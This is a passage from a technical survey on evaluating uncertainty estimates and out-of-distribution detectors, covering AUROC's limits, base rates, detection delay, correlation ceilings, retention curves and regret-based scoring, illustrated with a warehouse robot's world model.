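ImageNet's classes are so diverse that it is hard to say which other classes are near them. Zhang and colleagues therefore classified its OOD sets as near or far by how well existing detectors did on them, so scores on the near sets are lower partly because of how those sets were chosen.

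No method had the highest AUROC on every benchmark. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the simplest score, one minus the highest probability, had an AUROC of 0.76 on the near sets and 0.85 on the far sets. ASH, which removes many of the network's internal signals before computing a score, reached 0.78 and 0.96. On CIFAR-10, the simple score did better, with 0.88 and 0.91 compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for ASH.

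Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred picture of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer. When they added corrupted and restyled pictures to the in-distribution side of the ImageNet test, most methods' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10, and the simple score's fell from 0.76 to 0.61. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a medical version of the benchmark, instead rewards detectors for flagging such shifts, since classifiers with little training data may not cope with them. Flagging a blurred image can therefore lower a detector's AUROC on one benchmark and raise it on the other. Neither benchmark's AUROC depends on whether the classifier got the image right.

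Uncertainty estimates can also do worse than chance. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise surgical instruments. When it identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments from another dataset. Confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.34 on that dataset. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) multiplied one feature of hospital patients' records by factors from 10 to 10,000. Most of the models became more certain as the factor increased, and their AUROC fell to well below 0.5, even though larger factors should make detection easier.

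### The best possible detector ignores the model's errors

Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ be the density of in-distribution inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ that of OOD inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to identify the best score:

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

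At any given false-alarm rate, no score detects more OOD inputs than the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. Flagging a small region around $x$ raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and the detection rate in proportion to $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$, so flagging the regions with the highest ratio first yields the most detections for a given false-alarm rate. Therefore, no score's ROC curve rises above that of the ratio at any point, and no score has a higher AUROC.

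The ratio contains neither the model's loss nor the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a robot moves to a new warehouse where much of the floor is blue:

| Place | Share of training steps | Share of steps in new warehouse | Ratio | World model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue floor | 1% | 65% | 65 | 1 mm |
| Main aisle | 80% | 30% | 0.38 | 1 mm |
| Loading ramp | 19% | 5% | 0.26 | 50 mm |

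The best possible OOD detector has an AUROC of 0.83, yet it flags the blue floor, where the model is accurate, and ranks the ramp as the most familiar place. A score equal to the model's true error would rank the ramp highest and the other two places equally, but its AUROC would be 0.43, worse than random guessing. The conflict also appears in practice. On CIFAR-10 images, Paplhám and colleagues found almost no agreement between ranking methods by OOD detection and ranking them by how well they identify regret.

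A detector that uses only the input cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, such as the unseen soapy film. The input densities with and without the shift are equal, so their ratio is 1 everywhere and every score computed from the input has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that also uses the outcome can detect that the robot slid further than predicted, but only after the slide.

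### When shifts are rare

Suppose shifted inputs occur once in 10,000 steps, and a monitor catches 95% of them but raises false alarms on 5% of other inputs. In a million steps, it catches 95 of the 100 shifted inputs and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. In 1,000 steps, the robot would hand over to its backup unnecessarily about 50 times.

The same monitor looks far better on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues pair 45,000 ImageNet photographs with 49,000 from SSB-hard, and 95% of the alarms would be real with that mix. AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common shifts are. Some papers add a metric based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision does depend on the mix, but these papers compute it for the benchmark's mix, in which OOD inputs may outnumber in-distribution ones.

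The missed shifts matter more for the proof. The million steps contain five misses across 1,000 runs, or 0.005 per run. If each miss can break the error bound, that is 50 times the running example's budget of 1 in 10,000. Staying within the budget requires a detection rate of 99.9%, even if nothing else goes wrong. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, 95% detection with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99. Lowering this detector's threshold until it catches 99.9% of shifts raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 42%.

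The calculation assumes that shifted inputs occur in isolation. If they come in stretches of 100 steps, such as a wet patch that takes that long to cross, only about 1 run in 1,000 includes one. A monitor that caught 95% of the stretches at their first step, before any harm, would leave about 5 unprotected runs in 100,000, half the number allowed. Safety would then depend critically on how quickly the monitor raises the alarm, which AUROC does not measure.

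Engineers also have to fix the threshold before they know what the shift will be. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took ODIN, a published detector for CIFAR-10, and set one threshold that gave 5% false alarms. The detector missed 4% of the pictures in Tiny ImageNet, 11% of those in LSUN (a set of scenes) and 51% of the house numbers, although its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90. A monitor that detects 95% of the inputs from one type of shift may therefore detect far fewer from another.

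### High AUROC without any shift

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests OOD detection on the trajectories of an acting policy, which is closer to the robot's situation. The policy lands a simulated spacecraft in episodes of up to 500 steps. At step 166, the benchmark introduces a fault such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control, or a change in how far the craft moves per step. Eight detectors score every step, and the benchmark covers nine types of fault with 20 episodes each.

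Computing AUROC by comparing scores from before and after a fault begins can overstate how well a detector identifies faults if its scores also change with time. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 under this test. But when Mittag and colleagues ran it on clean trajectories and labelled everything from step 166 onward as faulty, its AUROC was still 0.81. Its score changes between the early and late parts of a landing even without a fault, so its AUROC largely reflected elapsed time.

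Their *matched-time* correction removes this effect by comparing each score after the fault begins with scores from the same time steps in a clean episode started from the same random seed. The drift detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, close to chance. The best detector, which compares each observed state with the predictions of an ensemble of learned dynamics models, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87. Disagreement among an ensemble's predictions, which can be measured without knowing the outcome, had a matched-time AUROC of 0.72.

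Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is incomplete. A fault that affects the craft during flight also changes its path, so a detector may score well by detecting the unusual location rather than the fault. This matters for a safety monitor because by the time the craft reaches that location, it may be too late for a backup to help.

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. When the fault exaggerated the craft's movements, its AUROC was 0.93, but its alarm came an average of 297 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334. A detector based on simple statistics of recent steps had an AUROC of 0.90 and took only 27 steps. The slow detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to any clean validation step, which prevents most false alarms but delays real ones. When the fault affected only steps that used the main engine, the slow detector's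 AUROC fell to 0.64 and it never raised an alarm before the episode ended. These results come from one simple environment, so the detectors' ranking may not carry over to other machines, but a detector with a high AUROC could warn too late in any setting.

### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors are unsuited to the task, and that better scores or larger models will not fix them. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network did not have to distinguish dogs from cats during training, so its internal features for the two overlapped almost completely. A detector that measures distance in those features had an AUROC of 0.54.

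Detectors based on the classifier's confidence don't distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Confidence may be low for an in-distribution photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp, and high for an OOD input that strongly resembles one class. Li and colleagues found that, across 14 ImageNet models, such detectors missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images.

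Epistemic uncertainty should increase with distance from the training data, so it seems a better candidate for detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues object that it also shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited data, a Bayesian classifier becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment with an approximate Bayesian classifier, more training data made OOD detection worse.

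The objection is correct for OOD detection, but part of this behaviour is desirable in an error estimate. If the extra data have made the model accurate on the blue floor, its epistemic uncertainty there should be low, even if the robot rarely visited such floors in training. The danger is that low uncertainty about the weights can also produce low uncertainty on inputs the data never covered. For example, a classifier trained on a billion images of cats and dogs can have little uncertainty about its weights and still classify an aeroplane as a dog.

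Modelling the density of the training inputs directly doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar density flags inputs far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The density ratio flags only large positive values and reaches 0.92. Even a perfect density model falls short because the best detector also depends on the OOD density, which is unknown.

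Li and colleagues found that training on examples of OOD inputs supplies the missing information when the examples resemble the later OOD inputs. One common version, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers, reduced the classifier's accuracy on pictures with covariate shift by more than 10%. They recommend first deciding whether a system should handle a shift or detect it, and developing detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That estimate would be a better answer to the detection question, but a safety proof would still require knowing how large the model's error is on that input.

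### The case for AUROC, and the alternatives

AUROC is useful for a first comparison of monitors. It requires no threshold, so it can be used early on, before anyone knows how much harm a false alarm will do. It also fairly compares scores on different scales, such as mutual information in bits and disagreement in millimetres, and its results are comparable across test sets with different proportions of OOD inputs.

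However, AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so the monitor with the higher AUROC can be worse at the threshold a user needs. Suppose one monitor scores 90% of shifted inputs higher than any familiar input but can't distinguish the remaining 10% from familiar ones. Its AUROC is 0.95. A second monitor scores every shifted input higher than 80% of familiar inputs but can't distinguish shifted inputs from the other 20%. Its AUROC is 0.90. To catch 99.9% of shifted inputs, the first monitor must falsely flag 99% of familiar inputs, and the second only about 20%.

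Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the *area under the threshold curve* (AUTC), a metric that takes the threshold into account. It applies to scores between 0 and 1 and averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds, so lower is better. Detectors get a better AUTC when they leave a wide gap between familiar and OOD scores. But rescaling the scores changes AUTC, and the metric can also rank the wrong detector higher. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), although at 5% false alarms SNGP missed 14% of the OOD pictures and ODIN only 4%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise also reporting the error rates at one fixed threshold, chosen without using the final OOD test sets. For a safety case, those rates are more informative than AUROC or AUTC.

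A more fundamental change is to judge monitors by how well they detect the model's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls this *out-of-model-scope detection*. Under this definition, a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. The paper found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and do not show which monitor catches errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal and points out that even the training data usually contain inputs the classifier gets wrong.

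*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows that AUROC can also serve this purpose if the label "OOD" is replaced with "wrong". In the new warehouse, if an error above 10 millimetres counts as wrong, only the ramp steps are positive cases. The score equal to the true error then has an AUROC of 1, and the density ratio, which was the best possible OOD detector, has an AUROC of 0. This version requires a known correct outcome for each input, so it can't use inputs such as the house numbers. It also treats all errors above the cut-off alike, so the result would be the same if the model's error on the ramp were 50 metres instead of 50 millimetres.

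## Correlation between error and uncertainty, and retention curves

Correlation coefficients and retention curves measure whether errors tend to be larger when the stated uncertainty is higher. Unlike AUROC, they use the size or rank of each error, and they don't require bins or a set of OOD inputs.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Suppose the robot's world model makes five predictions of stopping distance and attaches a standard deviation $\sigma$ to each:

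| Prediction | Stated $\sigma$ (mm) | Observed error (mm) | Rank of $\sigma$ | Rank of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. With $a_i$ for the absolute error and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}$$

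A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. For the five predictions, $r = 13/\sqrt{10 \times 50} \approx 0.58$.

The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to the ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / (N(N^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of prediction $i$. In this example, it is $1 - 84/120 = 0.30$, which is lower than the Pearson value because E's large error counts as only one rank above B's.

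The two coefficients can favour different uncertainty scores. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) compared such scores for a clothing-image classifier. One score had a higher Pearson correlation with the classifier's mistakes than another (0.497 against 0.353) but was worse at ranking them.

### Tracing a retention curve

An *error-retention curve* shows how the average error falls as someone corrects the model's predictions, starting with the most uncertain. A corrected prediction has an error of zero but still counts in the average. For the five predictions:

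| Share retained | Corrected so far | Mean error (mm) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 80% | E | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 60% | E, D | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 40% | E, D, C | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 20% | E, D, C, B | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0% | all | 0 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.98 under the error curve, where lower is better. Correcting the largest errors first would give 0.70. A random order gives 1.5 on average, which is half the initial mean error.

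The last column shows the *F1-retention curve*, which Malinin and colleagues introduced with the Shifts data. The curve requires a choice of which errors are acceptable. If errors of at most 2 millimetres are acceptable, then predictions A, C and D are acceptable. At each step, retaining a prediction counts as classifying it as acceptable. Precision ($P$) is the share of retained predictions that are acceptable, recall ($R$) is the share of acceptable predictions that are retained, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. With 80% retained, precision is 3/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.86. The area under this curve is 0.56, and higher is better. The best possible order would give 0.71.

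In some fields, researchers discard uncertain predictions instead of correcting them, and plot the average error of the rest as a *confidence curve* or *sparsification curve*. For the five predictions, its values are 3, 1.5, 2, 2 and 1. The rise from 1.5 to 2 shows a ranking mistake, because D, the prediction discarded at that step, was perfect. The error-retention curve can't show such a rise, since correcting a prediction never increases the total error.

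### The Shifts baselines

The Shifts baselines date from 2021, so they are useful mainly for understanding the metric. The table gives the area under the error-retention curve on the combined in-domain and shifted evaluation data. The random-order columns give half of each model's mean error, which is the expected area if the uncertainties were uninformative.

| Task and error measure | Single model, random order | Single model | Ensemble, random order | Ensemble |
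|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, squared error | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Precipitation, error rate | 0.222 | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.164 |
| Translation, 100 minus quality score | 36.6 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Vehicle motion, weighted distance (m) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The ensembles did best in every comparison, but the area under a retention curve depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its uncertainties rank its errors. In translation, the ensemble's area was 0.23 lower than the single model's. About 0.22 of that came from better translations, so the ensemble's uncertainties were hardly better at identifying bad ones. In the temperature task, the ensemble's area was almost 1 lower, and better accuracy explains only about 0.33 of that. The single model's variances did no better than a random order there by this measure, though with squared error a few very large errors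 can outweigh thousands of well-ranked predictions.

Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can dominate the area under the error-retention curve, especially when most errors are of similar size, and they proposed the F1 curve as a remedy. In the temperature task, the area under the F1 curve was 43.4% for the single model and 52.4% for the ensemble, but in vehicle motion it rose only from 65.0% to 65.1%. F1 still depends on accuracy and, like AUROC, ignores how far an error exceeds the acceptable limit.

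Sometimes the less accurate model has the smaller retention area, which means its uncertainty estimates must be better at identifying bad predictions. Malinin and colleagues tested two network designs for vehicle motion prediction, using a likelihood-based error measure. The ensemble with the larger average error (65.2 against 56.7) had the smaller retention area (10.6 against 15.2).

Another remedy is to subtract the best possible curve from the sparsification curve and report the area between them, known as AUSE. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) tested it on four synthetic datasets and on depth estimation from paired cameras. The paper describes Spearman correlation as generally unsuitable and AUSE as preferable, but notes that AUSE has no upper limit and may fail when the uncertainty is nearly constant. Later metrics also normalise the area or replace the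 error with regret.

### Dividing every uncertainty by 1,000

Suppose a programming mistake divides all five standard deviations by 1,000. The Pearson correlation stays at 0.58, the Spearman correlation at 0.30 and the retention area at 0.98. But if a verifier uses a radius of $3\sigma$, the original radii run from 3 to 15 millimetres and contain all five errors, while the new ones run from 0.003 to 0.015 millimetres and contain only D's error of zero. A proof that relied on the new radii would be unsound.

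Spearman correlation and retention curves stay the same under any change to the uncertainties that preserves their order, so they can miss even subtle distortions. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, compares two published models of the uncertainty in predicted reaction rates. Both models ranked the predictions identically, so their confidence curves were identical too. But one model's 95% intervals were too wide by a factor of up to eight, and the other's by a factor of at most two. Average coverage did not distinguish the models either, since both sets of intervals contained 99.5% of the errors.

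There is a case for ignoring scale on purpose. *n-MeRCI* (2019) made scale independence a design goal, so that a method gains no advantage from stating large uncertainties. Its metric looks for the smallest factor that makes a chosen share of the errors fit inside the rescaled uncertainties, then judges how wide those are on average. If engineers are going to rescale anyway, the original scale hardly matters. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) follows this practice for models of atoms and molecules. It reports the Pearson correlation and, where needed, multiplies ensemble disagreement by a factor $\alpha$ fitted on separate data:

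$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

For the robot's five predictions, $\alpha$ is 1.18. After the programming mistake, it is about 1,180, which gives the same rescaled uncertainties. But an $\alpha$ fitted on a dry floor may be far too small for a soapy one, and a correlation measured on the soapy floor wouldn't show that.

A second metric can expose the problem. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026), on neural simulators of physical systems, reports both the correlation and the share of true values within two standard deviations of the prediction. That share should be about 95% for normally distributed errors, but in the example above it would fall to one prediction in five.

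### The 0.80 ceiling

Even a perfect estimate of the standard deviation $\sigma$ can correlate weakly with the error, because $\sigma$ describes how widely errors scatter, and a wide distribution still produces many small errors.

Assume that every stated $\sigma$ is exactly right. Each error is then $\sigma Z$, where $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of $\sigma$. The average of $|Z|$ is

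$$c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |z|\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

Let $m$ be the mean of $\sigma$ over the test set and $v$ its variance, so that $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = v + m^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma, |e|) = c\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] - m \cdot cm = cv$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(|e|) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] - c^2m^2 = v + (1 - c^2)\,m^2$$

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation:

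$$r = \frac{cv}{\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{v + (1-c^2)\,m^2}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + (1 - c^2)\,m^2/v}}$$

The denominator is always greater than 1, so $r$ stays below 0.80. How far below depends only on how much $\sigma$ varies relative to its mean:

| Standard deviation of $\sigma$ divided by its mean | Correlation of a perfect estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.76 |

If the robot drives only on uniform dry concrete and every $\sigma$ is close to 1 millimetre, the correlation is close to zero even if they are all correct. The limit of 0.80 is specific to Gaussian errors, and for Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, it is 0.71. Spearman correlation can approach 1 if $\sigma$ ranges over many orders of magnitude, but it is also close to zero when $\sigma$ hardly varies.

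Weather forecasters faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped to predict the error of an ensemble forecast from its spread. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error, and that the correlation should be larger where the spread varies more from day to day. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* adds that the correlation can't separate the reliability of the forecast system from the stability of the weather.

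Chemists have since also found that even correct uncertainties can correlate only modestly with individual errors. Pernot drew 1,000 errors from normal distributions with exactly the stated standard deviations and found a rank correlation of 0.49. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties*, ran a similar simulation and got 0.55. When they limited the standard deviation $\sigma$ to a range more typical of chemical data, where the largest value is about three times the smallest, the correlation fell to 0.31. When they averaged 100 errors for each value of $\sigma$, it rose to 0.99.

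Without a known ceiling for the correlation, researchers have interpreted similar values in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one team that took values between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence that uncertainty is a useful proxy for error, and another that took 0.52 as a warning against trusting the ranking. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) advises against using the correlation for comparisons or validation without a target value. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) calls Spearman correlation a standard metric and still treats higher values as better, as does the 2026 work on neural simulators with Pearson correlation.

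Because the score depends on the spread of $\sigma$, whoever chooses the test set for a dataset shift benchmark largely determines the result. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a network on noisy values of $x^3$ for $x$ between $-4$ and $4$. On test points from the same range, the Spearman correlation was 0.05. With the same network and uncertainty estimates, it rose to 0.65 when they extended the test range to between $-6$ and $6$, so that a third of the points lay outside the training range.

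Small ensembles lower the agreement further, because the five networks of a deep ensemble give only a rough estimate of the spread. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examined the slope of squared error against ensemble variance, which should be 1, in European weather forecasts. The finite number of members pulled the slope away from 1 even in experiments designed to exclude all model error.

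### Simulated errors as a reference

Rasmussen and colleagues estimate the Spearman correlation that would be expected if the stated uncertainties were correct. They draw an artificial error for each prediction from a normal distribution with the stated $\sigma$, compute the correlation, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The average is the target for the observed correlation.

Comparing correlations with their targets can reverse the ranking of two uncertainty estimates. In one of their tests, on the energy needed to remove an electron from a metal compound, a network trained to output its own uncertainty had a correlation of 0.41, while uncertainties based on a molecule's distance from the training data had a correlation of 0.22. But the targets were 0.56 and 0.27, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06, so only the distance-based estimate was consistent with its target. It was also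 better calibrated. The typical error rose by 0.85 units for each unit of stated uncertainty, compared with 0.27 for the network.

Pernot applies the same idea to whole curves in *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (2022). The usual reference curve comes from removing the largest errors first, so matching it would require $\sigma$ to predict each individual error. He replaces it with the average curve from simulated errors, which depends on the stated uncertainties' values as well as their order, so the test also checks their scale. For a model of diffusion in materials, the uncertainties were about $\sqrt{2}$ times too large. The distance between the observed and simulated curves was 9.5, where chance alone would rarely produce more than 1.1. Dividing every uncertainty by $\sqrt{2}$ left the observed curve unchanged but reduced the distance to 0.77, within the new limit of 0.83.

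Even a perfect match does not provide the radius a proof needs. Pernot recommends curves based on root-mean-square error because their reference is the same for every error distribution with the stated standard deviation, from uniform to heavy-tailed Student's t. This makes the curves convenient for testing $\sigma$, but, like ENCE, they leave rare extreme errors untested.

### Noise counts as error

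Observed errors include randomness in the outcome, so an uncertainty estimate can correlate highly with them without containing any information about what the model has failed to learn. Suppose half of the robot's stops are on smooth floor, where stopping distance scatters by 1 millimetre, and half are on rough floor, where it scatters by 10. A world model that predicts both distributions exactly has zero regret, yet its predicted $\sigma$ has a correlation of 0.64 with the observed error, all of it due to aleatoric uncertainty. The correct epistemic uncertainty is a constant zero, so its correlation with the error is undefined.

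In the Shifts baselines, the better uncertainty estimate depended on the metric. For temperature, Malinin and colleagues compared an ensemble's total variance with the variance of its members' mean forecasts, which captures only epistemic uncertainty. Total variance had the larger F1 area (52.4% against 49.8%), but the variance of the means was better at separating shifted from in-domain data (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.66). The pattern was the same for precipitation. They also note that noise dominates the error-retention curve at low retention, once the systematic errors are gone.

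A developer who selects an uncertainty measure by retention area will therefore tend to choose total uncertainty. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid large errors from any cause. But a verifier whose world model already includes the scatter on rough floor needs a bound on the remaining error, because adding total uncertainty would count the scatter twice.

### One confident failure

Suppose a test set has 10,000 predictions with an average error of 1 millimetre. The prediction with the smallest $\sigma$ has an error of 50 millimetres, enough to clip a shelf. This failure can lower the Spearman correlation by at most about 0.0006. It adds 0.005 millimetres to the area under the error-retention curve, which would be about 0.5 for a random order. Pearson correlation and areas based on squared error change more, but the same change could come from one terrible prediction or thousands of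 mediocre ones.

In the ECE example, failures at this rate exceeded the robot's safety budget many times over. A correlation measured one step ahead also may not hold over a long rollout.

### When a ranking is enough

These metrics suit a system in which people check a fixed share of cases. If a remote operator can review 500 of the robots' 10,000 predictions each day, only the order of the $\sigma$ values determines which 500 the operator sees, so dividing every $\sigma$ by 1,000 would not change the selection. The same applies to *active learning*, where engineers choose which new examples to label. Pernot considers a steadily falling confidence curve sufficient for active learning, and judges both reaction-rate models suitable despite the difference in their intervals.

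When review capacity is fixed, the score at the matching retention level is more useful than the area under the curve, which also includes review rates nobody would use. Malinin and colleagues assumed that users would reject at most 5% of inputs, so they reported F1 at 95% retention. On vehicle motion prediction, the ensemble raised this score from 88.4% to 89.7%, while the areas under the F1 curve were nearly equal, at 65.0% and 65.1%.

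Reviewing a fixed share of predictions works less well when conditions change. If 200 of the 10,000 predictions are dangerously wrong on an ordinary day, a perfect ranking lets the operator review all of them. If soap on the floor raises the number to 2,000, the operator still reviews only 500, and 1,500 dangerous predictions go unreviewed even with a perfect ranking. To stop the robots on such a day, the system would need a threshold in millimetres instead of a fixed share.

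## Scoring the reducible part of the error directly

Correlations and retention curves count the scatter on a rough floor as error, although no model could predict it. Comparing the model with the best possible predictor, which knows the true distribution of outcomes, removes that part. The difference is the model's *regret*. At an input $x$ it is

$$E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$$

where $T(x)$, the total risk, is the model's expected loss and $A(x)$ is the expected loss of the best possible predictor. $A$ is the aleatoric part of the risk, and $E$ is the epistemic part.

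The formula for regret depends on the loss. Let $p$ be the true distribution of outcomes at $x$ and $q$ the model's forecast, with means $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$. Let $y^*$ be the most probable outcome and $\hat y$ the model's choice.

| Loss | Aleatoric part $A$ | Regret $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Entropy of $p$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ |
| Brier score, summed over classes | $1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$ | $\sum_y (q(y) - p(y))^2$ |
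| Error rate | $1 - p(y^*)$ | $p(y^*) - p(\hat y)$ |
| Squared error | Variance of $p$ | $(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2$ |

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, is zero only if the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Paplhám and colleagues give the example of a picture that shows a cat with a true probability of 0.9, while the model assigns a probability of 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. Under the error rate it is zero, because the model still predicts the most probable class. Anyone reporting a model's regret therefore has to name the loss.

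### Mutual information and variance as expected regret

A model can't compute its own regret, because it doesn't know $p$. A Bayesian learner can do the next best thing. It treats each candidate model in its posterior as the truth in turn, computes the regret of its averaged forecast, and takes the mean. Under log loss the result is exactly the mutual information from the entropy decomposition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, w) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x, D)\big) = I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

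Under squared error, the expected regret (the reducible part of the error) is the variance of the candidates' mean predictions, which an ensemble approximates by its members' disagreement. These two popular measures of epistemic uncertainty therefore estimate regret.

Measures such as mutual information estimate the average regret, which is a problem for a verifier because the actual regret can be much higher or lower. For a coin that nobody has tossed, with every bias equally likely, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecast of 50% has a regret of 0.53 bits. If it is fair, the regret is zero. The regret exceeds 0.28 bits whenever the probability of heads is below about 20% or above about 80%. So even with a perfect prior, the mutual information is lower than the regret for about 40% of coins.

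Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, prove that if abstaining carries a fixed penalty, expected regret is lowest when the predictor abstains whenever the posterior mean of the regret exceeds that penalty. Their example is a straight line fitted to ten points, with noise that grows from left to right. A rule that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2 would refuse at least 87% of inputs, including those at the centre of the training data, because the noise alone exceeds 2 there. The regret rule excludes the noise and abstains only where ten points leave the line itself too uncertain.

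### The regret-coverage area

To test an uncertainty score against regret, one accepts the inputs with the lowest scores and computes the average regret of the accepted ones. Repeating this for every share of accepted inputs gives the *regret-coverage curve*. It resembles the confidence curve, with regret in place of observed error. Suppose a robot spends equal time in four places:

| Place | Aleatoric part $A$ | Regret $E$ | Total risk $T$ |
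|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rough floor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Loading ramp | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New tiles | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A score equal to the true regret accepts the places in the order shown. The average regret after each step is 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.225, so the area is their mean, 0.094. A score equal to the true total risk accepts the new tiles before the rough floor, although the model is most wrong on the tiles, and its area is 0.148. A random order gives 0.225. Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area so that the best order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. On this scale, ordering by total risk scores 0.41.

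What if an operator cares about both quantities? Suppose the model should handle as many inputs as possible while the average risk of the accepted inputs stays below one limit and their average regret below another. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. The proof gives each limit a price, $\nu_r$ per unit of risk and $\nu_\gamma$ per unit of regret. Accepting an input is worthwhile if its total price, $\nu_r(A + E) + \nu_\gamma E$, is below the value of handling one more input. Collecting terms gives $\nu_r A + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma) E$. Regret contributes to both limits, so it never gets less weight than noise. If only the risk limit matters, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the rule ranks inputs by total risk. If only the regret limit matters, $\lambda$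 is 1. With equal prices the score is proportional to $A + 2E$, and the robot would accept the main aisle, the ramp, the rough floor and the tiles in that order, which matches neither of the orders above. (The theorem assumes finite averages and no ties between scores.)

The rule needs the true $A$ and $E$. Its limits apply to averages, so the accepted inputs can still include a few with very large regret.

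### Do the usual benchmarks favour the same methods?

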